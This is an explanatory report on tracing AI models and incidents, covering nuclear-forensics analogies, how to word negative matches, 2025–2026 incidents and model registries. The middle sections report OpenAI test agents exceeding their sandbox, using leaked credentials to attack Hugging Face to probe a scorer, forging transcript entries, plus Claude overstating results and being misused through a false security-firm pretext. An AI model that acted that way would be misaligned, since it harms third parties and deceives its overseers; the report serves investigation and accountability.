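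Some exclusions don't need a complete library. Uranium decays at a known rate, and its decay products show how long ago someone last purified it. The IAEA gives the example of fuel that is 30 years old in a state whose only plant opened ten years ago. The fuel's age alone makes it inconsistent with that plant's output, even if the library lacks data on most batches.

Dates can sometimes rule out a checkpoint even if it is missing from the collection. If a model with no access to outside information describes an event that happened in June, the developer cannot have saved that model in March. Records of computing use could support a similar argument if they showed that the developer had no capacity to train another model. These exclusions depend on a fact about all the developer's possible checkpoints, which investigators have to prove separately.

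If a state finds no match in its own library, it can ask another state to check. The IAEA says that states have no duty to share sensitive information, so a lack of reply doesn't show that the other state also found no match.

### What the Galaxy Serpent exercises found

An international working group of nuclear forensics practitioners tested these libraries in a series of online exercises called Galaxy Serpent. *Galaxy Serpent*, by Borgardt and Wong, describes the first exercise, in which 18 teams took part in five rounds during 2013 and 2014. The organisers gave each team data on three reactors, drawn from published measurements of spent fuel from 14. The teams built model libraries from these data and then judged whether a hypothetical seizure of spent fuel was consistent with their reactors. In each round the seizure came from one team's reactor, so the other teams should have concluded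 that the fuel was not from theirs.

About three-quarters of the teams reported findings consistent with the true origin, and the rest did not finish. Borgardt and Wong conclude that all the teams that finished had evaluated the seizure correctly, though with different levels of confidence. They acknowledge that the exercise was artificial, with a closed set of reactors and only one class of material. Many teams found it hard to assign a confidence level because their data were limited.

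The British team, Jones, Goulermas and colleagues (2015), gives a less favourable account in *A Comparative Study of Nuclear Forensic Methods and Lessons Learned*. They report that the seized fuel was not in the data they had received, but that they could not conclude it was inconsistent with their reference data. They call their conclusions "misleading". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless perhaps the organisers accepted a hedged answer as correct.

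Three British institutions had analysed the data separately, using different methods, and all supported the same conclusion. Their agreement gave little protection against error because they all relied on the same incomplete data. The same could happen if several AI laboratories ran different tools on one reference collection. Jones and colleagues blame the incomplete database, particularly where the missing data are essential to the case. A team with data on only three reactors also has few examples of how closely fuel from an unrelated reactor can resemble its own, so it can barely estimate g.

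The published fuel measurements had no stated uncertainties, so the organisers also had to estimate them before anyone could judge whether a new sample fell within a reactor's range. Similarly, a single stored answer from a language model does not show how much the model's answers vary.

A later exercise used artificial data on uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills produce from ore. *Exercising National Nuclear Forensics Libraries*, by Marks, Fitzgerald and colleagues, describes 822 records in four classes, each record with up to 45 measured properties. The classes were distinct but overlapped somewhat, and the designers left gaps in the data to make the task more realistic. According to *Results from the third Galaxy Serpent tabletop exercise*, the teams received three seized samples and had to check whether each was internally consistent before comparing it with their libraries.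 The same check would be useful for AI evidence. If a disinformation campaign used two models, a search that treats its posts as the work of one may find no match, even if both models are in the collection.

Teams in the exercises were also asked whether two materials under investigation were consistent with each other (*Twenty Years of Collaborative Materials & Galaxy Serpent Exercises*, 2020). Answering this question requires no reference entry for the source. After a negative search, investigators can keep the evidence as an unnamed entry and compare it with later cases. They may find that two attacks involved similar models long before anyone identifies the developer.

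In May 2026 the nuclear field's working group finished its eighth exercise on real material, with 27 laboratories and 17 law enforcement agencies taking part (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026). AI laboratories could run their own blind exercises, provided the true source is missing from some of the collections.

### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

Copying a weights file leaves the original intact, so a developer can find every checkpoint in place and still have lost control of one. Uranium theft reduces the stock, and a state may discover the shortage when it checks its accounts. A stock-take that finds nothing missing is therefore much weaker evidence against theft for a developer than for a uranium plant.

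Nuclear material can also pick up traces of the places where people kept it. The IAEA's 2015 guidance, *Nuclear Forensics in Support of Investigations*, notes that dust, minerals and pollen on a sample may reveal a smuggling route, and that contaminated objects may show where someone handled the material. So even if a sample matches nothing in a nuclear library, investigators may still learn where it has been from the dirt on its container. A weights file need not carry any trace of the servers that stored it, so investigators have to look for such clues in logs and on the storage device.

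The IAEA assumes that each batch of material has its own signature, but identical copies of a checkpoint don't have individual signatures. Models also change faster than nuclear holdings. A reactor takes years to build, while fine-tuning a model may take an afternoon, so an accurate estimate of a model collection's coverage can become too high within weeks.

In some ways, models are easier to investigate than nuclear material. Many nuclear forensic tests use up part of the sample, but investigators with a weights file can repeat a test as often as they like and send an exact copy to another laboratory. These advantages improve the sensitivity of a test but don't increase coverage.

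### Wording the finding

Under the IAEA's 2015 guidance, examiners should state their confidence in every finding. Even a preliminary summary should give the key assumptions and any alternative explanations that remain credible. The final report should also identify data that do not fit the conclusion and explain why the examiners discounted them.

An examiner who reports a negative match should first give the date of the collection, the number of entries from each relevant developer, any entries they could not test, and the threshold. They should also report near misses. If the threshold was 0.70 and one checkpoint scored 0.69, reporting only "no match" would omit something the court would want to know. The examiner could then calculate a likelihood ratio from the 0.69 score, and that ratio might favour the developer's involvement.

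Three claims about a negative match need separate sentences. "No listed checkpoint passed the threshold" is a fact about the search. "The source is probably not in the collection" is an inference that depends on the test's sensitivity and the prior probability that the source was listed. "The developer probably did not make the source" also depends on how much of the developer's work the collection covers and on the other evidence in the case. Phrases such as "not of company X's origin" or "X is excluded" leave out these inferences.

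A report on the earlier example, with 60% coverage and some matches between relatives, might read:

> The examiner compared the suspect model with 50 of the developer's checkpoints held on 1 September 2026. None passed the threshold the examiner had set before the test. In trials under similar conditions, the test detected 95% of listed checkpoints and 70% of unlisted checkpoints from the same developer, and falsely matched 5% of other developers' models. The examiner assumes a 60% probability that, if the developer made the suspect model, its source checkpoint is among the 50. On these figures, the negative result is about six times as probable if another developer made the model as if this one did. The result does not rule out an unlisted checkpoint from this developer, especially one trained from separate starting weights.

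The report deliberately gives a ratio instead of the 14% probability, which is right only if the two hypotheses were equally probable before the search. If the other evidence had put the probability of the developer's involvement at 80%, the same finding would reduce it to 39%, and if it had been 10%, to about 2%. In court, the judge or jury normally weighs that other evidence.

The coverage estimate will probably draw the most questions in cross-examination, so the examiner should show how the ratio changes across plausible values. In this example, the result would be about four times as probable under the rival hypothesis if coverage were 0.3, and about 13 times as probable if it were 0.9. If nobody can defend even a rough range, the examiner should report the search results for the listed checkpoints and offer no opinion on whether the developer made the model.

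## How incidents have been traced through accounts, credentials and logs

In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, investigators relied mainly on stolen passwords, storage accounts and request logs to trace what had happened, and little on comparing models. The most complete example is the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but didn't know which model was behind it. At first, OpenAI knew only that its agents had misbehaved, not whom they had attacked.

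### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intruder that ran code on a server that processed datasets. From there it collected credentials (the passwords, tokens and keys that give access to a system) and spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. After an AI-based monitoring system flagged the intrusion, the company ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity in hours instead of the usual days.

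Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this work, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers.

A second, more detailed timeline followed on July 27. It covers roughly 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, 7,677 of them on July 11, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

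Hugging Face could tell from the log that thousands of actions came from many short-lived computing environments, directed by software that looked like a tool for security research. But the company said in its July 16 disclosure that it did not know whether the attacker's agents ran on a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open-weight model.

The output tests described earlier work poorly on a command log, because it contains mostly commands, whose form depends heavily on the task and the agent software. Wang and colleagues could identify the model behind a coding agent partly because they chose its tasks, which Hugging Face could not do with its attacker. The log also mixed the work of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, with that of an internal research model that was in no outsider's reference collection. A matching tool might have named GPT-5.6 Sol, identifying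 the right developer but the wrong model for most of the attack.

Accounts and network addresses could easily have led investigators to innocent people. The agents logged in with credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, so some of the malicious requests were made under the names of ordinary users. The agents also sent traffic through an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open. An investigator who traced that traffic would have reached Modal first and then its customer, neither of which was responsible. OpenAI (2026) later counted four accounts on four outside services that its models had used during the incident. One account was a relay and staging point, and another stored data.

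### How the two investigations met

OpenAI read about the breach before it knew of its own part in it. According to its August 26 technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives July 16 for this contact, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. At that point, OpenAI could have truthfully said it had no evidence that its models were responsible. Searching customer accounts would not have produced any, because the agents were running in a research environment.

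On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual requests involving the identities and permissions of an internal research system. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. They saw no connection with Hugging Face at that point. The activity behind the alert targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure and had not contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

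The security team examined the files left behind and found that the agents had kept files for their attacks in an account on an outside storage service, which the report calls Organization 1. The preserved files included Hugging Face credentials. On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the breach, and that its own investigation had also found the storage account, along with the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

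A modern credential is usually a long random string, so two investigations would not find the same one by coincidence, but two separate intruders could have copied it from the same leak. OpenAI's agents had found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset, where others could also have found them. A credential taken from inside Hugging Face's servers would be much better evidence of a single incident, although the agents also put some stolen data in public repositories. OpenAI does not specify in its report which kind the two replaced credentials were. It concludes only that the overlap made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident.

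The storage account and the hostname made the case much stronger. Any other explanation would require a second intruder who had the same credentials, used the same storage account and left the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's records. Of the three, only the hostname points to OpenAI without relying on information from OpenAI. On its own, it would have been a lead rather than proof, because attackers can plant misleading names and this attacker did leave decoys. The report doesn't specify when Hugging Face noticed the hostname.

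This evidence linked the attack to an organisation before anyone outside OpenAI knew which models were involved. Investigators then used OpenAI's records to identify the models.

### What the August reports added

OpenAI's first account, on July 21, described a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later, OpenAI explained that the pre-release model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The August report attributes most of the attack to this prototype and a smaller role to GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, one GPT-5.6 agent repeated another agent's technique to run code on a different Hugging Face server. A third model, also internal, took part in the July 19 activity against OpenAI's own systems. Even with full access to its own logs, OpenAI took weeks to determine what each model had done. It did not shut down one little-used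 checkpoint from the prototype's family until July 29, six days after reporting that all work with that family had stopped.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers estimate that roughly 95% of the agents involved ran the research prototype and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, though they can't rule out a small contribution from other models.

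The researchers based this on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had found most of them by searching its records for the message board's name. To check for gaps, the researchers randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The model collections discussed earlier usually lack such a direct estimate of coverage.

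The transcripts were necessary because the agents shared credentials. One agent would find a working token and post it on the board, and agents in other test runs would then use it. Investigators could therefore trace a token in Hugging Face's log to the group, but not to one agent or even to one of the two models. OpenAI had also given many research agents the same login for an internal software service, which made its own access logs less informative.

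The two companies' records agree on timing. Hugging Face's log and the message board both show activity peaking on July 11. Hugging Face says it cut off the intruders on July 13, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' transcripts are consistent with this. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's later timeline, so the two accounts aren't fully independent, but Hugging Face had detected and described the attack before it knew who was responsible.

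The reports differ somewhat on the agents' motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the test. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. A victim who saw only the commands could easily have mistaken this behaviour for espionage.

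The transcripts are not fully reliable. The agents believed that the scorer would read them, and some learned to make the record show a different command from the one that had run. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such false entries. All those the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to notice. Most transcripts also omit a little of the agent's activity, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but they cannot rule it out.

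There was so much text that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They acknowledge that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. They could not question the research prototype because OpenAI had restricted access to it. This was a sensible safety measure, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing the prototype's answers with evidence from another case.

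OpenAI set the investigation's dates and could remove any non-public information from the published text. The researchers and the company agreed on seven questions. Six closely follow questions METR had published earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent six days at the company. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

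These limits affect the central finding less than the details, because Hugging Face had its own evidence and OpenAI was admitting fault rather than accusing someone else. The evidence for which of the two models did what comes almost entirely from records that OpenAI selected and supplied.

### Incidents discovered late

OpenAI's report shows how long a developer can hold the relevant records without understanding them. On May 26, during unrelated research, agents found six exposed Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository. OpenAI's systems logged the requests, and an internal team noticed some forbidden internet use at about the same time. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

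After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed records of the reasoning and actions in millions of runs, using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour. It found other cases in which models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on outside services, and it began notifying the services' owners. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

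Other incidents also came to light late. AI agents accessed a Medicare portal in June 2026, but this did not become known until August. An incident in a May test of Google's Gemini was confirmed only in September. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest of them in April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that one model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. The owners of those systems would probably have seen only a harmful package from an unknown publisher, with nothing to connect it to an AI developer's test.

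If an investigation starts late, the victim's logs may already have been deleted. For example, if a website deletes its access logs after 30 days, its record of an agent that entered on May 26 would be gone by June 25, more than a month before OpenAI first mentioned such cases publicly. The developer might still have its own log, but nobody could compare it with the victim's. The Hugging Face link was easy to confirm partly because both companies were investigating in the same week.

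### Who stood behind the account

When an outsider misuses a hosted model, the provider's logs are good evidence of what the account did but much weaker evidence of who controlled it. Even a payment or network address may belong to a reseller. If 1,000 organisations use the same proxy service (an intermediary that hides its customers' addresses), traffic from that service could equally have come from any of them.

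In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping it while banning accounts and notifying victims. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work.

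Anthropic's logs can support the claim that these accounts used Claude for attacks. They are less reliable evidence of whether the attacks succeeded, because Claude sometimes overstated its results and reported credentials that did not work. Confirmation of success has to come from the targets' systems, as it did in the Hugging Face case.

Anthropic also stated with high confidence that GTG-1002 was a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but it did not publish its evidence. Some security researchers criticised the report for omitting indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or file hashes, which would let other defenders look for the same intruder. The Chinese government routinely denies sponsoring hacking. Anthropic may well have good evidence that it cannot reveal without helping the attackers, but readers cannot check whether it does.

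OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has the same gap. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI noticed low-level activity on July 1, 2026. On July 24 and 25, it saw 4,000 users send 16,000 prompts that fitted one pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation. The users were getting the model to reveal reasoning that OpenAI normally hides, which would be useful for training a rival model by distillation.

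Users averaged only four prompts each on the two July days. A single account would have looked unremarkable, and OpenAI could see the campaign only by comparing many accounts. Such a comparison can show that a technique is spreading without proving that one organisation is behind it. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so more than one group was able to discover the method.

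OpenAI attributes only a "core cluster" of the 15,000 users' activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot, and says it is unclear whether all the activity was related. According to Johnson, OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution, and the company told him it would share nothing more "for security reasons". He asked Moonshot for comment, but his article includes no reply.

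American companies and officials had already accused Moonshot of distilling US models. Those accusations may make the new one more plausible, but they are not evidence about who used these accounts. Security experts cited by Johnson say that Chinese companies buy thousands of accounts on black and grey markets. If so, investigators could learn little about the real users from the registered names, and other customers of the same sellers could leave similar traces.

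OpenAI could support its claim with evidence of payments from Moonshot, connections from Moonshot's own network or prompts containing Moonshot's internal code. It would also help if a later Kimi model showed unusual traits of the copied reasoning, although output tests have trouble distinguishing deliberate distillation from shared training data. OpenAI could show sensitive evidence to an independent examiner and publish only the conclusion. OpenAI says it shared information about the incident with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but that is not a published check of the link to Moonshot.

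OpenAI competes with Moonshot, and Anthropic's report about GTG-1002 drew attention to its own model's abilities. These interests don't make the claims false, but they also deserve some weight, because the public has only the accuser's word for who was behind the accounts. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the developer gave evidence against itself and the victim could confirm it.

### When the weights run on someone else's machines

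Once an offender has a model's weights, the developer has no account or request log to examine, and whoever runs it can switch off any other logs.

This separation was complete in Hugging Face's own investigation. The company put thousands of attack commands through GLM-5.2 and noted with approval that none of the data left its environment, so Z.ai would have had no record of the work. Z.ai would also have no record of a criminal who ran GLM-5.2 on rented machines to plan an attack.

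The platform that distributed the weights may have download records, but these leave out anyone who got the file from a friend or a mirror site. For stolen weights, the developer's storage logs might show who copied the file, but not who later bought or ran it. What developers should record about their checkpoints is therefore a separate question from what they log about their customers.

If the Hugging Face attackers had used an open-weight model, investigators would still have had the evidence on the victim's side. The stolen credentials, the storage account and a hostname might have led them to someone. A cloud company could have had billing records for the machines, and police who seized those machines might have recovered the weights file and prompts. But each step would have depended on an intermediary that kept records and agreed or was compelled to share them. The model's developer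 would not have received an alert like the one of July 19 or called the victim with a list of the victim's passwords.

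## Public registries as a reference collection

Where no provider has logs, investigators have to compare a suspect model with known ones. Several governments now require AI developers to register or document their models, but as of December 2026 the public records are not a ready source of models for comparison. They mostly list companies, products or model names, which investigators cannot compare with a suspect file.

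### What an entry needs

For an investigator to run a comparison, a registry needs the following for each model:

- **An identifier for each checkpoint.** A name alone is not enough, because it may cover several versions of a hosted model.
- **A hash or a weight fingerprint.** A hash finds exact copies of a file, and a fingerprint can also find derivatives.
- **Reference answers or sealed access.** With sealed access, an examiner can send the model prompts without receiving its weights. Investigators who have only a suspect model's outputs need one or the other.
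- **Parentage.** Without it, a match with one of Nvidia's Qwen-based models could send investigators to the wrong company.
- **Dates.** The registry should record when the developer saved and released the checkpoint, and when it made the entry, so that nobody can invent an entry after a dispute begins.
- **Retention after withdrawal.** A thief can go on using a checkpoint for years after its developer has retired it.

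Chang and colleagues describe a "model bill of materials" for recording a model's parentage. It would list base checkpoints, merges, and the models that generated training data or acted as teachers. These records would help investigators tell distillation from inherited weights.

None of this requires a registry to store weights. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, SELF's fingerprint of 4,096 numbers takes up about 16 kilobytes, and DistDNA's reference data consists of 640 answers per checkpoint. A trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes.

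The earlier formula for a negative match, LR = 1 − Cs, shows why names are not enough. If an entry has nothing to compare, the test's sensitivity s is zero and the ratio stays at 1, even if the registry lists every model the developer has made (C = 1). A list of names can still show investigators what their own collection lacks. If an official list has 60 models and investigators have reference data for 45 of them, they know to look for the other 15.

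### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly those trained with very large amounts of computation. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. A notification can therefore record a model before its training is finished. It must include the information that shows the model meets the criteria, but it need not include a hash, parentage or sample answers.

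The Commission must also publish a list of these models and keep it up to date. The article sets no deadline for the first list, doesn't say what an entry must contain, and protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so the public list will probably include little more than the names of models and providers. Keeping it up to date could also mean removing withdrawn models, which an investigator would want to stay on the list.

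The technical documentation that providers must write is more promising. Annex XI of the Act requires it to cover the model's architecture, training data, computation and release date. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice also asks for the names of any general-purpose models the provider modified, and for evidence of authenticity where available, such as a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files. Signatories commit to keeping old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a report by the Arabic news site Arab 48.

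For a closed model, the form allows the service's web address instead of a hash. The authorities may therefore have hashes only for models that anyone can download, not for the closed models whose theft would matter most.

Providers keep the documentation themselves, and the authorities have to ask for it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, has been able to request documents, run evaluations and issue fines. The office sent its first formal requests on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

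That duty had begun a year earlier, although models already on the market had a transitional period. Arab 48 also points out that a request does not prove a breach. Even so, anyone estimating a registry's coverage should not assume that every company has filed what the law requires.

If a provider's documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, which could produce the reference answers that investigators need. But the Office has this power to enforce the Act and study systemic risks, so police might need a separate legal basis to use the answers in a fraud case.

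The EU's separate database of high-risk systems is of limited use for identifying models. It covers products for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and lists their trade names, providers and intended uses, so two rival recruitment tools could run on the same model and have unrelated entries. Help Net Security reports that the rules for these systems will not apply until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

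### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that both laws set the threshold for a "frontier" model at more than 10²⁶ operations and for a "large" developer at more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical transparency reports.

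The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires such a report to give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The release date is the only item an investigator could use in a comparison. The Act does not require a version number, although a developer would find it hard to write the report without naming the model.

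A developer has to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers set their own threshold for substantial modification in their published safety frameworks, so one report may cover several checkpoints. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. The research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face would not have needed a report because OpenAI never released it.

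State officials in New York will see more than the public, but little that would help them identify a model. Large developers must send them summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Incident reports give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Neither kind of report has to identify a checkpoint, and both are exempt from public records requests. Developers have to report the theft of weights only if it leads to death, injury or one of the large-scale harms the Act defines.

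New York also requires large developers to register. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists the registration fields: the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. Developers must renew the entry at least every two years, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed, without the contacts. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the portal is open and large developers have until January 1 to register.

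None of these fields describes a particular model. The register may still save time in an emergency because officials will know whom to call at each company, but this helps only if investigators already suspect the right developer.

### China

China's filing system mainly covers services rather than checkpoints. Under rules from 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion must file their name, the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes part of each filing. It also publishes lists of approved generative AI services, which include the name of the model or service, the company, the region and the date.

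In China, applications built on a model that another company has filed must display that model's name and filing number. Investigators can therefore see which model the operator claims to use, a disclosure that the American state laws do not require. But the operator could switch models without saying so, and the public lists have no hashes or sample answers to check the claim against. Approval involves safety tests of a service's answers, so regulators may hold some reference answers that outsiders cannot use.

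The table compares these records. "No" means that the rules do not require the item, although a developer may supply it.

| Record | Who can see it | What it lists | Hash or fingerprint | Answers or access | Parentage | Dates | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU list of systemic-risk models | Public, except trade secrets | Models | No | No | No | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU notifications | Commission | Models | No | No | No | Within two weeks of meeting the criteria | Not specified |
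| EU technical documentation | AI Office, on request; customers see part | Models | Under the code, for distributed files | AI Office can evaluate the model | Under the code | Release | Ten years under the code |
| EU high-risk database | Mostly public | Products | No | No | No | Market status | Not specified |
| SB 53 and RAISE transparency reports | Public, with redactions | Released models | No | No | No | Release | Redacted details, five years |
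| RAISE incident and internal-use reports | State officials | Incidents and risks | No | No | No | Incident | Not specified |
| New York register | Developers' names public, contacts restricted | Developers | No | No | No | Two-year renewal | Not specified |
| China's filings | Names public, assessments restricted | Algorithms, models and services | No | Perhaps, from approval tests | Declared model, for applications | Filing | Not specified |

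### Voluntary collections

Hugging Face's hub is much closer to a usable reference collection, because it holds the weights. Investigators can download an open model, calculate any fingerprint and run it to collect answers. The hub displays a SHA-256 hash for each large file and keeps a history of changes. Publishers can also name the base model in the description, but Chang and colleagues warn that such documentation can be incomplete, ambiguous or incorrect.

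The hub's main weaknesses are that it has few closed models and that publishers can delete their files. Investigators who may need a model later should save a copy or at least a fingerprint. Existing fingerprint catalogues are far smaller than the hub. The two that Chang and colleagues used hold 184 and 1,159 models, while the hub holds 1.86 million.

Developers can also sign their model files. They use a secret key to produce a signature for each file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. C2PA, an industry coalition best known for signed records of how photographs and videos were made, builds on this in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. The guidance describes a signed record called a manifest, which contains the hash of each model file and a list of "ingredients". For a fine-tuned model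 or a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights that works only with its base model), the ingredients are the base model and the dataset used for fine-tuning.

C2PA also recommends a separate record for each intermediate checkpoint that names the previous checkpoint and the training data. If developers followed this advice, investigators could trace later versions back to a shared checkpoint. The model's output can also have a manifest, which may identify the model and the prompt.

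A model's manifest is usually a separate file, so a thief can take the weights without it. If investigators get the manifest from the developer, the hash it records can still identify an exact copy of the weights. A manifest's signature shows who made its claims but not whether they are true, so someone who wants to hide a model's true parent can validly sign a false manifest.

If a developer won't release versions based on its intermediate checkpoints, C2PA accepts a record of the final model alone, which leaves outsiders with no way to learn about those checkpoints. C2PA's guidance also provides a format for records but does not create a central collection, so a developer that signs all its records but doesn't share them does not add to the coverage of public registries.

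Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Attribution as Retrieval* that investigators can identify an image's generator without the model's weights. They built a small registry with only one, five or ten sample images for each generator. Each colour value in a digital image is an eight-bit number, and the five highest bits hold most of the visible picture. Their method discards these and records whether the other three are all zero. A neural network converts the resulting pattern into a list of numbers, and the method attributes the image to the generator of the registered image with the most similar list.

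Researchers tested image matching on eight generators and a category of real photographs. With one registered image per generator, the closest match had the right label 40.4% of the time, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 54.1% with five images per generator and was 54.0% with ten. With ten images, accuracy ranged from 98.5% for BigGAN, an older generator, to 13.1% for Wukong, barely better than chance.

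On a second set of images, ten samples per category gave 62.3%, but only after the researchers had merged generators with similar noise patterns. They put DALL-E, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney in a single category. These come from four different developers, so an investigator who found a match with that category would not know which company to ask.

The accuracy is too low to support an accusation, but anyone who can obtain a few images from a closed generator can add it to the registry without its developer's cooperation. The network then needs only brief further training. As tested, it is a closed-set tool, because it attributes every image it judges to be artificial to a registered generator. The researchers nevertheless call the approach suited to open-set problems because new generators are easy to add.

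| Collection | What it lists | Hash or fingerprint | Answers or access | Parentage | Dates | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face hub | Files and their versions | Hash; anyone can calculate a fingerprint | Full weights | If the publisher states it | Upload history | Until the publisher deletes the model |
| C2PA manifests | Files, including checkpoints if the developer chooses | Hash | No | As the signer declares it | If the signer adds a timestamp | Depends on who keeps the manifest |
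| Sample-image registry | Generators | No | One to ten images | No | No | As long as the registry keeps the images |

### Which models are missing

Almost all of these records omit models that nobody outside the developer has used, as well as most intermediate checkpoints. Suppose investigators suspect that a large developer made the source. They estimate that, if it did, there is a 50% chance the source is a current public model, a 15% chance it is an older version of one, a 25% chance it is an unreleased model and a 10% chance it is an intermediate checkpoint.

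A registry with full reference data for every current public model would have a coverage of 0.5. If a test with 95% sensitivity found no match, the odds that this developer made the source would fall to about 0.53 of their earlier value. Including older versions would lower that to 0.38, and including everything, to 0.05. Most of the benefit therefore comes from models that the public laws do not cover.

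New York's register omits small developers because it covers only companies above the revenue threshold. The Act also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model usually falls outside the register too, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computation that company itself used or intends to use. The EU's documentation rules cover smaller models, but Arab 48 notes that some open-source models are exempt from parts of those rules unless the models pose systemic risk.

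The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows. The Commission's August requests went to Chinese companies as well. But the Act does not cover models offered only in other countries, and New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

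Criminals who fine-tune a model to help with fraud are unlikely to register it. A registry can still help if it includes the open model they started from, since many weight tests and some output tests can detect its derivatives. Full records of widely used base models may therefore be more useful in such cases than trying to register every fine-tune.

### The case for a fuller registry

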